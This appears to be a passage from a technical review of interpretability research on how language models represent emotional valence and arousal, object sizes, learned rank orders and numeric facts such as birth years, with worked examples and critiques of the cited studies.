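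Some of this order comes from the words themselves. *World Properties without World Models* averaged the static word vectors in stories that avoided naming the character's emotion. These averages distinguished stories about one emotion from stories about the others with an area under the curve of 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embedding model might show a similar structure. A valence axis is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred how a character feels.

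### Emotion across layers

Valence appears at different depths in different models. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using only nine stories per emotion. In Apertus, the first component was almost unrelated to valence in the first half of the model, but its correlation with valence rose above 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, with stories written by Apertus, the correlation peaked at 0.79 at layer 13 and fell to near zero by layer 18.

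Gemma probably still represented valence despite the fall. The overall arrangement of the emotion vectors changed little between these layers, so valence may have moved from the first component to others. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the valence direction often changed from layer to layer. In Apertus, with its own stories, the directions from any two layers had a cosine similarity of at most 0.49 in absolute value. Some of this variation may be noise, because there were so few stories. Still, a direction found at one layer may not work at another, even if the emotions keep the same relative positions.

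Some researchers propose that different layers handle different aspects of emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that in six models, early layers detected whether a text was emotional, but only middle to late layers distinguished between eight emotions. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that models also process good and bad news at different depths. It compared sentences about getting accepted into a PhD programme, getting rejected, and, as a neutral case, receiving an email about the programme. In three small models, patching from the rejection sentences into the neutral ones had its largest effect at 14 to 27% of the model's depth, while patching from the acceptance sentences had its largest effect at 53 to 66%.

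If this is right, a single axis from negative to positive would be too simple, but the evidence is weak. The score compared words such as "congratulations" and "thrilled" with mostly neutral words such as "okay", "noted" and "received", so it measured how warm a reply was more than how negative it was. The location of the peaks also depends on which tokens the patch covers. If the patch replaces the activations for every token at a layer, all later layers receive the same input as in the original sentence, and the effect should be the same at every layer.

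Context changes emotion vectors much as it changes the sentiment direction, but negation has a different effect. Sofroniew and colleagues compared people who said they were feeling an emotion with people who said they were not. Early layers responded similarly to the emotion word in both cases, but by the late layers the response to the negated emotion had dropped to nearly zero. Negated sentiment words instead moved to the opposite side of the sentiment axis. This difference makes sense, because someone who is not angry is not necessarily happy.

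### Why arousal is harder to recover

No single principal component captures arousal well. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, built vectors for 27 emotions from labelled online comments, mainly studying Llama 3.1 8B. The first component had a correlation of up to 0.89 with valence, but the highest correlation between any single component and arousal was 0.54. Combining several components with ridge regression raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found that arousal was spread over the second and third components in some layers. Measuring arousal from the second component alone will therefore underestimate how well a model represents it.

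The correlation of 0.87 is probably too high, because it was measured on the same 27 emotions used for the fit. With 27 data points, k unrelated components would explain on average k/26 of the variance in an ordinary regression, so ten of them would give a correlation of about 0.62 by chance.

Sun and colleagues then tested the axes on 44,728 English words that people had rated. The correlation with the ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the gap to arousal depending on the situation, which an isolated word does not supply. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the raters did not see a situation either. The raters may have imagined one, or the arousal axis may not have generalized well beyond the 27 emotions.

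Other evidence does support a role for context. Hollowell also built emotion vectors from Gemma's input word vectors, before any layer had processed the text. These vectors correlated with valence at 0.48 to 0.51 but with arousal at only 0.12 to 0.18, and the arousal correlation was not statistically significant in any of the six models. The individual words in a story evidently carry much information about how pleasant an emotion is but little about how excited the character is, so the models have to compute arousal from how the words fit together.

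The correlation with arousal also depends on the stories used to find the vectors. In both models that van der Ben and colleagues studied, the highest correlation was above 0.40 when Gemma wrote the stories, but at most 0.21 when Apertus wrote them. The Apertus stories may contain fewer signs of calm or excitement, so a weak arousal axis can result from the texts rather than the model under study.

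### One axis or two?

Tigges and colleagues noted that polarity may not be the only relevant direction, and found a second one that separates emotional ("valenced") words from neutral ones. If x is this direction and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y represents positive sentiment and x − y represents negative sentiment. Separate directions for positive and negative sentiment are therefore mathematically equivalent to one direction for polarity and one for the presence of sentiment. Asking which pair is the real one makes sense only if the model treats them differently.

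The two directions together can produce a V shape, as Choi and Weber (2026) found in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B (*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*). They asked the models to name the emotion in online comments, and treated two emotions as far apart if a classifier could easily separate their activations. On a two-dimensional map of these distances, neutral was at the bottom of the V, with negative emotions along one arm and positive emotions along the other. Human ratings form the same shape because people tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions as more exciting than mild ones.

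On such a map, an emotion's distance from the bottom of the V gives its intensity, and the arm it lies on gives its polarity. Suppose an emotion with valence v has the position (v, v²). For v = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, the second coordinate is 4, 1, 0, 1, 4. The two coordinates are uncorrelated across these values, so principal component analysis finds two axes even though v alone determines both coordinates. A second component that correlates with arousal therefore does not by itself show that the model represents arousal independently of valence.

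If arousal is independent of valence, emotions with similar valence can differ in arousal, and the models separate such emotions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, "fulfilled" and "enthusiastic" are both pleasant but lie at opposite ends of the arousal component. Sun and colleagues also found sadness and anger far apart on their arousal axis. The emotions they studied formed a rough circle instead of a V, with distances from the centre varying by about 25 to 36% of the average distance, depending on the model. The circle need not conflict with the V, because it did not include neutral text as a point.

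Steering gives further evidence of a separate axis. Sun and colleagues added multiples of each axis while Llama answered neutral prompts, and used another model to score the valence and arousal of the text from 1 to 5. The largest changes were as follows:

| Direction added | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| more pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| more excited | negligible | +0.50 |
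| calmer | negligible | −0.16 |

The model's text can become more intense without becoming more positive or negative. But the effects of the two axes overlap, even though the researchers constructed the axes to be at right angles. Pushing the model towards pleasantness raised arousal almost as much as pushing it along the arousal axis.

A third place to look for intensity is the vector of the emotion itself. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more, and changed only the dose. In late layers, the position along the "terrified" vector was higher for a life-threatening 8,000 mg than for a safe 1,000 mg, while early layers showed no clear difference. The model had evidently combined the number with the rest of the message. However, terror is both very unpleasant and high in arousal, so movement along the vector could reflect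 lower valence, higher arousal, or something specific to fear.

The emotion vectors also affect what the model does. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities, adding the "blissful" vector to the description of an activity made Claude choose it more often, and adding the "hostile" vector made Claude choose it less often. The experiment used a single steering strength, so it doesn't show that adding more of a vector has a larger effect.

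Emotional intensity therefore needs at least a second axis, because valence alone cannot separate calm pleasure from excitement, or sadness from rage. Which axis separates "bad" from "terrible" is less clear. The correlations with continuous ratings suggest that stronger sentiment is usually further along the polarity axis, and the V shape suggests that it is usually higher on the arousal axis too. Finer differences in degree may also be less prominent than either axis. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) found that broad sentiment classes and families of emotion organized a model's activations more strongly than 28 specific labels did, although the specific labels were still recoverable. Nervousness and fear belong to the same family and differ partly in degree, so a method that identifies only the main axes of variation could easily miss the difference.

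## The sizes of animals and objects

Words such as "scorching", "often" and "terrible" express a degree as part of their meaning. "Mouse" and "whale" name kinds of animal, but most people who know the words also know which animal is larger. If a model's vectors order animals by size, the model has learned something about animals, which is different from learning that "gigantic" means more than "large".

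### Semantic projection

Researchers found an ordering by size in static word vectors before they looked for one in large language models. In *Semantic Projection*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018) drew a line from the vector for "small" to the vector for "large" and measured where each animal's vector fell along it. The journal version, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022), added tests with other kinds of vectors.

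Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "small" at (1, 1) and "large" at (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Four invented animals then have these positions:

| Animal | Vector | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| dog | (5, 0) | 3.0 |
| horse | (1, 5) | 4.6 |
| whale | (6, 4) | 6.8 |

The same vectors can fall in a different order on another line. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size, so they should be close together on the line from "small" to "large", but they should be far apart on a line from "safe" to "dangerous".

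Grand and colleagues used three words for each end of the scale. For size, these were "small", "little" and "tiny" at one end and "large", "big" and "huge" at the other. Pairing each word at one end with each word at the other gives nine lines, which they averaged. Averaging matters because the lines for a single feature point in quite different directions. A typical line was at nearly 60 degrees to the average of the other eight.

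The method also needs words for both ends of the scale. When the researchers projected onto the words for just one end, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.06, compared with 0.47 for the full method.

### Results for 52 pairs of category and feature

Grand and colleagues tested the method on 52 pairs of a category and a feature, such as animals and size, or cities and danger. The pairs came from nine categories, most with 50 members, and 17 features. For each pair, 25 people rated every member on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers started with 56 pairs but dropped four because the raters hardly agreed on them, including the size of clothing.

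The vectors came from GloVe, which learns from how often words occur near each other and was trained here on 42 billion words of web text. The researchers compared the projections with the average ratings using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line. Unlike a rank correlation, it depends on spacing as well as order. They also measured pairwise accuracy.

The correlation was above 0.5 for 25 of the 52 pairs, and the median pairwise accuracy was 65%. On both measures, 32 pairs were statistically significant (31 in the preprint). The results for size varied widely between categories:

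| Category and feature | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mythological creatures, size | 0.70 | 76% |
| Animals, size | 0.67 | 74% |
| US states, size | 0.35 | 58% |
| Cities, size | 0.14 | 56% |
| Animals, weight | 0.07 | 51% |

Only the results in the first two rows are statistically significant. The result for weight is odd, because larger animals are generally heavier. Positions on the size line would probably have predicted the weight ratings quite well, so the vectors seem to contain much of the relevant information even though the weight line did not capture it. The problem may be the words at the ends of the weight line, since words like "light" and "heavy" also describe colours, traffic and music.

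The method failed for cost in every category tested (cities, clothing and US states) and for speed in both categories tested (animals and sports). Danger and gender worked in every category, while intelligence worked for first names, professions and sports but not for animals, cities or states. The correlations ranged from −0.15 for the cost of cities to 0.94 for the gender of first names. Disagreement among raters explains only a little of this variation, since the correlation between the raters' reliability and the method's success was 0.39.

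A few extreme items, such as mice and whales, could produce most of a high correlation. To check this, Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each of the 32 successful pairs. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and median pairwise accuracy from 73% to 66%. The projections therefore also contain information about items in the middle, although they order those items less reliably. People also agreed with each other somewhat less about those items.

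Vectors from BERT did no better than GloVe over the 52 pairs, with a median correlation of 0.42.

### Different lines for different kinds of thing

Semantic projection uses the same size line for animals and cities. In *Context Matters*, Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019) object that people judge size in context. An ant is small for an animal but enormous compared with an atom.

As with "tall", the comparison changes the standard but not the order of the animals, so this example is not a problem for the method. It would be more serious if size corresponded to different directions for different kinds of thing. Suppose the invented vectors above also included Oxford at (2, 9), Chicago at (6, 6) and Tokyo at (10, 3). All three cities have a projection of 8.4 on the line from "small" to "large", so that line does not separate them. A line from Oxford to Tokyo has the direction (0.8, −0.6)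 and puts the cities at −3.8, 1.2 and 6.2. However, it puts the horse at −2.2 and the mouse at 1.0, which would make the horse smaller than the mouse.

Real cities may need their own line because a city is large if it has a large area or population, and neither makes an animal large.

Iordan and colleagues replaced the adjectives with example objects. For animals, their size line ran from "bird", "rabbit" and "rat" to "lion", "giraffe" and "elephant". For vehicles, it ran from words such as "skateboard" and "scooter" to ones like "spaceship" and "carrier". They tested the lines on ten other animals and ten other vehicles, which people had rated on 12 features each.

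They also changed the training text. One set of word2vec vectors came from all of English Wikipedia, about 2 billion words. Two others came from only the articles about nature (70 million words) or transport (50 million words). The table shows correlations with human ratings of size, where "matched" means nature articles for animals and transport articles for vehicles:

| Ends of the line | Training text | Animals | Vehicles |
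|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | All of Wikipedia | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Adjectives | Matched | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Example objects | All of Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Example objects | Matched | 0.93 | 0.85 |

For vehicles, almost all of the improvement came from the example objects, since even vectors trained on nature articles scored 0.82 when the example objects were used. For animals, the large improvement required both changes. When half of the training text was about transport, the correlation for animals fell from 0.93 to 0.65, although the total amount of text was about the same.

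Example objects worked better than adjectives on 18 of the 24 features and about equally well on another five. Adjectives worked better only for how dangerous animals are. Matched text gave the best result on 13 features and tied for best on nine.

These results suggest that the poor scores for size in some categories come partly from the choice of line. However, each category has only ten items. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.60 across ten animals has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Example objects also differ in properties other than size. Lions, giraffes and elephants are all associated with African wildlife, whereas rats and rabbits are not, so the line may partly measure that association. A small African animal such as a meerkat would help test this.

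### The same test in a large language model

A language model can take the category into account without new training if the prompt supplies it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, repeated the test of 52 pairs in Meta's LLaMA3-70B. For each pair, the prompt gave two examples showing the extremes of the feature within the category, then asked for the rating of another member. The researchers took activations from the second-to-last layer and built each line by subtracting the activation for the lowest item from that for the highest, such as whale minus ant for the size of animals.

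Spearman's rho between the projections and the human ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 pairs, with a median of 0.817. The weakest result was for the age of clothing, where GloVe had done fairly well (Pearson correlation of 0.56). The language model did better than GloVe on most pairs, even after the researchers removed items with extreme ratings.

The endpoints make part of the task easier. Someone has to know which animals are the smallest and largest before drawing the line, whereas the adjective method requires no knowledge of any animal's size. If the two end items count towards the score, they also raise it automatically, as they do on short scales of words. With the other items in random order between them, the average rho for n items is

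1 − (n − 2)((n − 2)² − 1) / (n(n² − 1)).

This is about 0.17 for the 34 animals in the original dataset and about 0.12 for a category with 50 members. Both values are far too small to explain a median of 0.817.

The comparison with GloVe is still uneven because GloVe's lines ran between adjectives, while the language model's ran between members of the category. Iordan and colleagues found that switching from adjectives to category members could by itself raise a correlation from 0.33 to 0.81 in static vectors. A fairer comparison would use whale minus ant in GloVe too.

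Another difficulty is that the activation may mainly represent the rating the model is about to give, since the prompt asks for one and the activation comes from just before the model answers. The line from ant to whale could then be a general line from low to high ratings, which would work equally well for speed or danger. The result shows that the model can work out the sizes of animals and that its activations reflect their order when a prompt asks about size, but not that "whale" and "ant" already lie at opposite ends of a size line in an ordinary sentence. Testing earlier layers and prompts that don't mention size would help settle this.

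Xu and colleagues themselves caution that models do not necessarily draw on these representations when they generate text normally.

### Interventions on size

None of these studies moved an object's representation along a size direction to see whether the model's answers changed, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so.

The closest study is *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025), which tried to steer two Gemma 2 models and a Qwen2.5 model towards comparing things by size or by kind. With a neutral prompt, the models were much better at judging similarity by kind than by size. Their representations also matched people's judgments of size less closely than judgments of kind, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 for size. The steering aims to change which property the model uses for a comparison, not its estimate of an object's size.

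The experiments that moved words along axes between opposites did not report separate results for size, but their side effects on other axes suggest a complication. Kozlowski and colleagues note that people tend to rate strong things as big. If a model's size and strength axes overlap in the same way, moving "dog" towards "large" would also make the dog seem stronger.

A test of size should also include questions about other properties. Researchers could move the activation for "dog" along the size line in small steps, each time asking the model how tall the animal is, whether it would fit in a car and whether it barks. If the line represents size, the height in the answers should rise steadily and the dog should eventually be too big for the car, but it should still bark. The question about barking is especially important for a line from ant to whale, because moving along that line might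 make the dog more like a whale in ways other than size.

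## Rank order in a small transformer and in size words

In ordinary text, a word's degree tends to correlate with its frequency, polarity and topic. Researchers can avoid this confound by inventing an order and training a small model on it from scratch. Nishit Singh did this in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, then looked for similar structure in a language model's activations for size words.

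### Learning an order from neighbouring pairs

If Alice is taller than Betty and Betty is taller than Carol, then Alice is taller than Carol. Psychologists call this transitive inference. With only three people, a child could answer correctly just by remembering that Alice is always the taller one and Carol never is. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that Bryant and Trabasso solved this problem by teaching children four neighbouring pairs from a series of five rods. They could then test the children on the second and fourth rods, neither of which is at an end of the series.

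Singh gave a similar task to a transformer with one layer and about 50,000 parameters. The items were 10, 15 or 20 arbitrary tokens with a hidden order. Training used only pairs of neighbouring items, and the model had to predict which item came first. With 15 items, there are 14 neighbouring pairs to train on and 91 other pairs to test. An end item appears in 25 of the test pairs, so the model could answer those by storing which item always comes first and which always comes last. It needs more information about the order to answer the other 66 reliably.

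The model learned to order the distant pairs. At the best point in training, the first principal component of the 15 items' input vectors had a correlation of 0.96 with their rank, up from almost zero before training. Singh chose that point by accuracy on the test pairs, so the result shows the structure at its clearest, but a random order of 15 items would almost never produce such a high correlation.

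The model was also more confident about pairs of items that were further apart in the order. Singh measured confidence as the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. People and many animals show a similar pattern, called the symbolic distance effect, judging distant pairs faster and more accurately than close ones. This makes sense if they compare positions on a mental line, whereas working through the items in between one by one should make distant pairs harder.

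Singh also found that items further apart in rank were further apart along the first component. This adds little evidence, because it follows almost automatically once the items are in the right order.

### Why the items form a line

Singh explains the line with a simplified model. Each item i has a vector hᵢ, and the model reads its score sᵢ = w·hᵢ along a fixed direction w of length one. Training requires the scores of neighbouring items to differ by at least a margin γ:

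sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ.

Many models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In the simplified model, weight decay acts as a penalty on the total squared length of the vectors, Σ|hᵢ|². The best solution meets all the margins with the smallest total.

We can split each vector into a part along w and a part pᵢ at right angles to it:

hᵢ = sᵢw + pᵢ, so |hᵢ|² = sᵢ² + |pᵢ|².

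The margins depend only on the scores, so pᵢ makes the vectors longer without helping to meet the margins. The best solution therefore has pᵢ = 0 for every item, which puts all the vectors on one line in the right order. This satisfies even the strict definition of a monotonic representation.

This argument depends heavily on the fixed readout. A model that reads only one direction gains nothing from using any others, but a real transformer has attention and other processing between the input vectors and the answer. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports that neural networks learned different solutions to this kind of task, which led to different predictions about behaviour.

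The simplified model also predicts equal spacing. Adding the same number to every score leaves the margins unchanged, and the sum of squares is smallest when the scores average zero. For N such scores,

Σsᵢ² = (1/N) Σ(sⱼ − sᵢ)²,

where the second sum covers every pair with i < j. Two items that are j − i places apart must differ by at least (j − i)γ. All these differences reach their minimum together when every neighbouring gap is exactly γ. With five items and γ = 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

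### Why the ends stretch

The trained model placed the middle items close together and the first and last further out. Singh suggests this is because a middle item has a margin to meet on each side, which pulls it towards the centre, whereas an end item has only one and can move outwards more easily.

This can't be right for the simplified model, because the proof of equal spacing already accounts for end items having only one neighbour. Moving the top item from 2 to 2.5 raises its squared score from 4 to 6.25 with no benefit to the model.

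The ends do stretch if we replace the fixed margin with logistic loss, which is closer to what Singh used in training. Let gₖ be the gap between items k and k + 1. The model now minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−gₖ)) + (λ/2) Σsᵢ²,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Logistic loss always rewards a wider gap, but the reward shrinks as the gap grows. Suppose we move every item above gap k up by the same tiny amount. Only that one gap changes, so at the best solution the reward for widening it must equal the cost of moving the items:

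1/(1 + e^(gₖ)) = λ × (sum of the scores above gap k).

For the top gap, the sum contains only the top item's score. The sum grows as we move down towards the middle, because each gap adds another positive score. Below the middle, each gap adds a negative score, so the sum shrinks again. The sum is therefore largest in the middle, so the left-hand side must be largest there too, which requires a smaller gap.

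With five items and λ = 0.1, the scores are approximately as follows:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic loss | −2.15 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 2.15 |

The end gaps are 1.30 and the middle gaps are 0.85. The middle gaps are smaller because widening one pushes many items away from the centre.

Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, derived a similar result for models trained with squared error. For n items, the score of the item in place j is proportional to

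sinh(((n + 1)/2 − j)θ), with cosh θ = (1 + p)/(1 − α).

Here p is the strength of the penalty, and α measures how much the model's features encode particular pairs instead of single items. The sinh curve is nearly straight around zero and gets steeper towards both ends. With 15 items and α = 0, the end gaps are 1.45 times as wide as the middle gaps for p = 0.01, and almost 9 times as wide for p = 0.1. The gaps become nearly equal as p approaches zero. If α is above zero, the end gaps are wider than the middle gaps even without a penalty, because the model partly memorises the pairs it was trained on.

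The correlation between score and rank is still 0.95 when the end gaps are almost 9 times as wide as the middle ones, so the 0.96 in Singh's model is compatible with very uneven spacing. The hidden order had no true spacing for the model to learn, so the wider gaps at the ends came from the training method. Uneven gaps between words in a language model could also come partly from how it was trained.

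### When the line disappears or never forms

The linear arrangement in Singh's model was temporary. Accuracy on the training pairs rose almost immediately. Later, accuracy on distant pairs and the first component's share of the variance rose together, then both fell as training continued.

The simplified model cannot explain this, since it describes only the best solution, not how training reaches it. If the line were also the best solution for the real model, we would expect further training to preserve it. But the real model also learns its readout and other layers, so its best solution may be different.

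Singh found that the line never formed without weight decay. This may not be true of other models. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, trained four-layer transformers without weight decay on neighbouring pairs from an order of seven items. The models still learned to order distant pairs, and did better the further apart the items were. But they had already learned to reason about many other orders, which may have helped.

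It also matters whether a model learns the order during training or reads it in the prompt. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the two cases in a two-layer transformer in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the model generalized to distant pairs, and the first principal component arranged the pairs by how far apart their items were and which came first. When every prompt gave a new order as a list of neighbouring pairs, the model learned to look up the pair in the list. It failed on distant pairs that did not include an end item, and its activations did not show this arrangement. When the model was trained on linear regression problems instead, it generalized to distant pairs and its activations showed the arrangement, even for orders given in the prompt.

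Russin and colleagues found that the distance effect can reverse in large language models. They asked models about familiar facts, such as which of two countries has more people, and about invented facts, such as which of two people is taller when the prompt lists only neighbouring pairs. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar facts and fell with distance for the invented ones. Forty people showed the same reversal when tested on pictures in a learned order and in new orders. A model can therefore answer questions about an order without already representing that order along a line.

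Language models can learn a new order through further training. Cheng and Lippl trained small Llama and Qwen models on neighbouring pairs from rankings of nine sports teams, some of them fictional. When they updated all of a model's weights, it generally ordered distant pairs correctly and did better on pairs that were further apart or included the top or bottom team. These results concern the models' answers, so they don't show whether the teams lay along a line in the models' representations.

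### Size adjectives, digits and months

Singh looked for lines in the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, using size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic", the digits 0 to 9 and the months. The model received each word by itself. If a word had several tokens, Singh averaged their activations.

The digits' positions on the second principal component had a correlation of about 0.81 with their numerical order. The first component mainly separated 0 from the other digits. The size adjectives were also partly ordered, with words for small things at one end and "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other. The paper is inconsistent about which set was ordered best. Digits come first in one passage, but sizes come first in the summary of the results. Months come last in both, with a correlation of 0.41.

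The result for digits is unlikely to be chance. If we shuffled the digits, the best of three components would reach 0.81 in either direction a little over 1% of the time. For 12 shuffled months, the best of three would reach 0.41 almost half the time.

Singh attributes the weak result for months to the calendar being a cycle, with December next to January. This is plausible, but a low correlation is poor evidence for a circle. If the months were evenly spaced around a circle, the correlation between calendar order and position along one axis could be anywhere from 0 to 0.79, depending on the axis's direction. The better of two perpendicular axes would reach at least 0.56. Checking whether the representations of December and January are next to each other would be a more direct test.

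The result for size adjectives may mostly reflect polarity, because Singh did not test the words for large things separately.

The correlations changed little from layer to layer. Singh suggests this is because the model had already learned these orders before the test. Testing words in isolation may also contribute, since later layers have no context to add to a single-token word. The correlations therefore don't show how the representation of "large" would change across layers in a sentence about a mouse or a city.

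### Separate directions for separate scales

Singh also trained a linear probe for each set of words and compared the probes' directions. The cosine similarity between any two was below 0.2 in absolute value at every layer, so the directions were almost at right angles. This suggests that the model has no single direction for order in general. The result is consistent with the finding that one intensity vector can rank many kinds of adjectives in BERT, because digits and months do not express intensity the way adjectives do.

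Low similarity is weaker evidence than it seems when each probe learns from only about ten words. Suppose sizes and digits did share an axis, but every word also had a component of its own, at right angles to the axis and to all the other words' components. A least-squares probe would partly use these individual components, because they also help it predict the ranks of its training words. If S is the sum of the squared positions along the shared axis, measured from their average, and t is the length of each individual component, the cosine similarity between the two probes would be

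S/(S + t²).

This falls below 0.2 when S is less than a quarter of t², even though the two sets share exactly the same axis. Such probes would also predict the ranks of held-out words poorly. In some middle layers, Singh's digit probe predicted ranks worse than always guessing the average would. A stronger test would project the digits onto the direction for size and check whether they are in order.

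### Changing an item's rank

Singh did not test whether either model uses these directions. Russin and colleagues ran such a test on other orders. In small transformers that had often seen one particular order, they found a rank direction at every layer and measured each item's position along it, *a*, relative to the average. They then multiplied *a* by a factor *g*. Setting *g* to 0 erases the differences in rank, and setting it to −1 reverses them.

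Erasing rank lowered accuracy at every distance and removed the distance effect. Reversing rank pushed accuracy below 50% and reversed the distance effect, so the models were most often wrong about the most distant pairs. The researchers also moved the items towards positions from an unrelated order. The further they moved the items, the more the models' immediate answers followed the new order. These results are good evidence that these models use the direction as a scale.

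The results were less clear in Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model. When the model was asked which of two US states had more people, erasing the rank direction lowered its accuracy and removed most of the distance effect, while erasing a random direction had little effect. But reversing the ranks did not lower accuracy below chance, and moving the states towards an unrelated order changed the answers only slightly. If the model only compared positions along this direction, reversing them should have made it answer that Oklahoma has more people than Florida. The model may also store population elsewhere, or the reversed activations may have been too different from its normal ones for later layers to use.

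## Birth years, populations and the magnitude of numbers

With numbers, we can check whether a model gets the spacing right as well as the order. We know that 1941 is 39 years after 1902, but we don't know how far apart "warm", "hot" and "scorching" should be. Some numbers are facts the model has to recall, such as the year of Karl Popper's birth, while others appear in its input text, such as "375".

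### Six kinds of fact in Llama 2

In early 2024, Heinzerling and Inui studied facts recalled by language models that are now old. They chose six properties from Wikidata, a public database, and sampled 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They asked the model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and recorded the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares regression to find directions in the activations that predict the model's answers.

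The results for Llama 2 13B were as follows, where a component is one direction:

| Property | Best R² | Components for the best R² | Components for 95% of it | Components for 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 | 3 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

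Most of the information lies in two to six dimensions out of 5,120, and the other three models gave similar results. Elevation had the lowest score in all four models, between 0.23 and 0.43.

One component was not enough to match the predictions made with two to six. For birth years, the first component alone reached between 50% and 60% of the best score, an R² of about 0.46 to 0.55. The other components don't necessarily measure time. If a model also represents people's professions and countries, and these are related to when they lived, several directions could each help to predict a birth year.

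### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui then added multiples of a single component to the activations for people and places they had not used to find it. They changed five neighbouring layers and up to four neighbouring tokens at once, because later layers can partly undo a change made in one place. The table shows some of the answers the model gave about Popper, with the size of the step as a share of the largest one:

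| Step | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| +0.6 | 1932 | 1955 | 1968 |
| +0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Component 1 moves the year in the right direction overall, from 1815 to 1941, but with jumps and reversals. The answer falls by 264 years between steps of −0.3 and −0.4, and returns to 1888 at −0.8. Component 2 only moves Popper's birth year later. Component 5 works best, although it is less closely related to the model's answers than component 1. Several directions can therefore change the same fact, and the best direction for changing it differs from the best one for reading it.

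A model's answers can be very strangely spaced even when the rank correlation is high. The model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. The largest step down along the first population component lowered this to 12,000, and the largest step up raised it to 7.5 billion, with a rank correlation of 0.98. These changes are a division by about 3 and a multiplication by almost 190,000, so the spacing is wrong on a logarithmic scale as well as a linear one. Heinzerling and Inui point out that the model may favour familiar figures, since 7.5 billion has been the population of the world and 1.3 billion, another of its answers, has been that of China.

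The model outputs only its most likely answer, so a gradual change in the probabilities can look like a sudden change of year. The jumps therefore do not show that the activations are unevenly spaced. The same problem arose when a model turned adverbs into percentages.

### Side effects on other facts

If a direction represents only birth years, shifting the model's activations along it should not change the model's answers about populations. Heinzerling and Inui tested this by shifting activations along the direction for one property while asking about another. The table shows the average rho between the size of the shift and the answer in Llama 2 13B. The tests also included the year a person started work, the area of a place and the year something was founded.

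| Direction for | Effect on the same property | Largest effect on another property |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.84 | 0.84 (start of work) |
| Death year | 0.82 | 0.68 (birth year) |
| Elevation | 0.88 | 0.62 (birth year) |
| Latitude | 0.76 | 0.61 (death year) |
| Longitude | 0.55 | 0.71 (area) |
| Population | 0.65 | 0.76 (birth year) |

Some side effects are reasonable, because someone born later should also start work later. The population direction also moves birth years more consistently than it moves populations, which is harder to explain. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that different properties may share a general range from small to large, which the model converts into a year or a number of people depending on the question.

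They conclude that the 13B model has more specific directions than the 7B model, with an average effect of 0.85 on the intended property and 0.58 on others. However, the nine published values for intended properties average 0.74. They did not report results for pushes along random directions, so we do not know how much of these effects a push of the same size in any direction would produce.

Elevation was the hardest property to read from the model's activations, but it had one of the most consistent responses when those activations were pushed along the direction. R² measures how well the model's positions match its answers across different places, while the intervention tests only whether the model's answer for one place rises with the push. A general direction from low to high numbers could therefore produce a consistent response even if R² were low.

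### Three accounts of written numbers

Researchers disagree about how models represent numbers written in the text. On a linear account, position rises in proportion to the number, so the gap from 100 to 1,000 is 100 times the gap from 1 to 10. On a logarithmic account, the two gaps are equal because each is a tenfold increase. On a digit-by-digit account, the model stores the hundreds, tens and units separately, and no single position represents the whole number.

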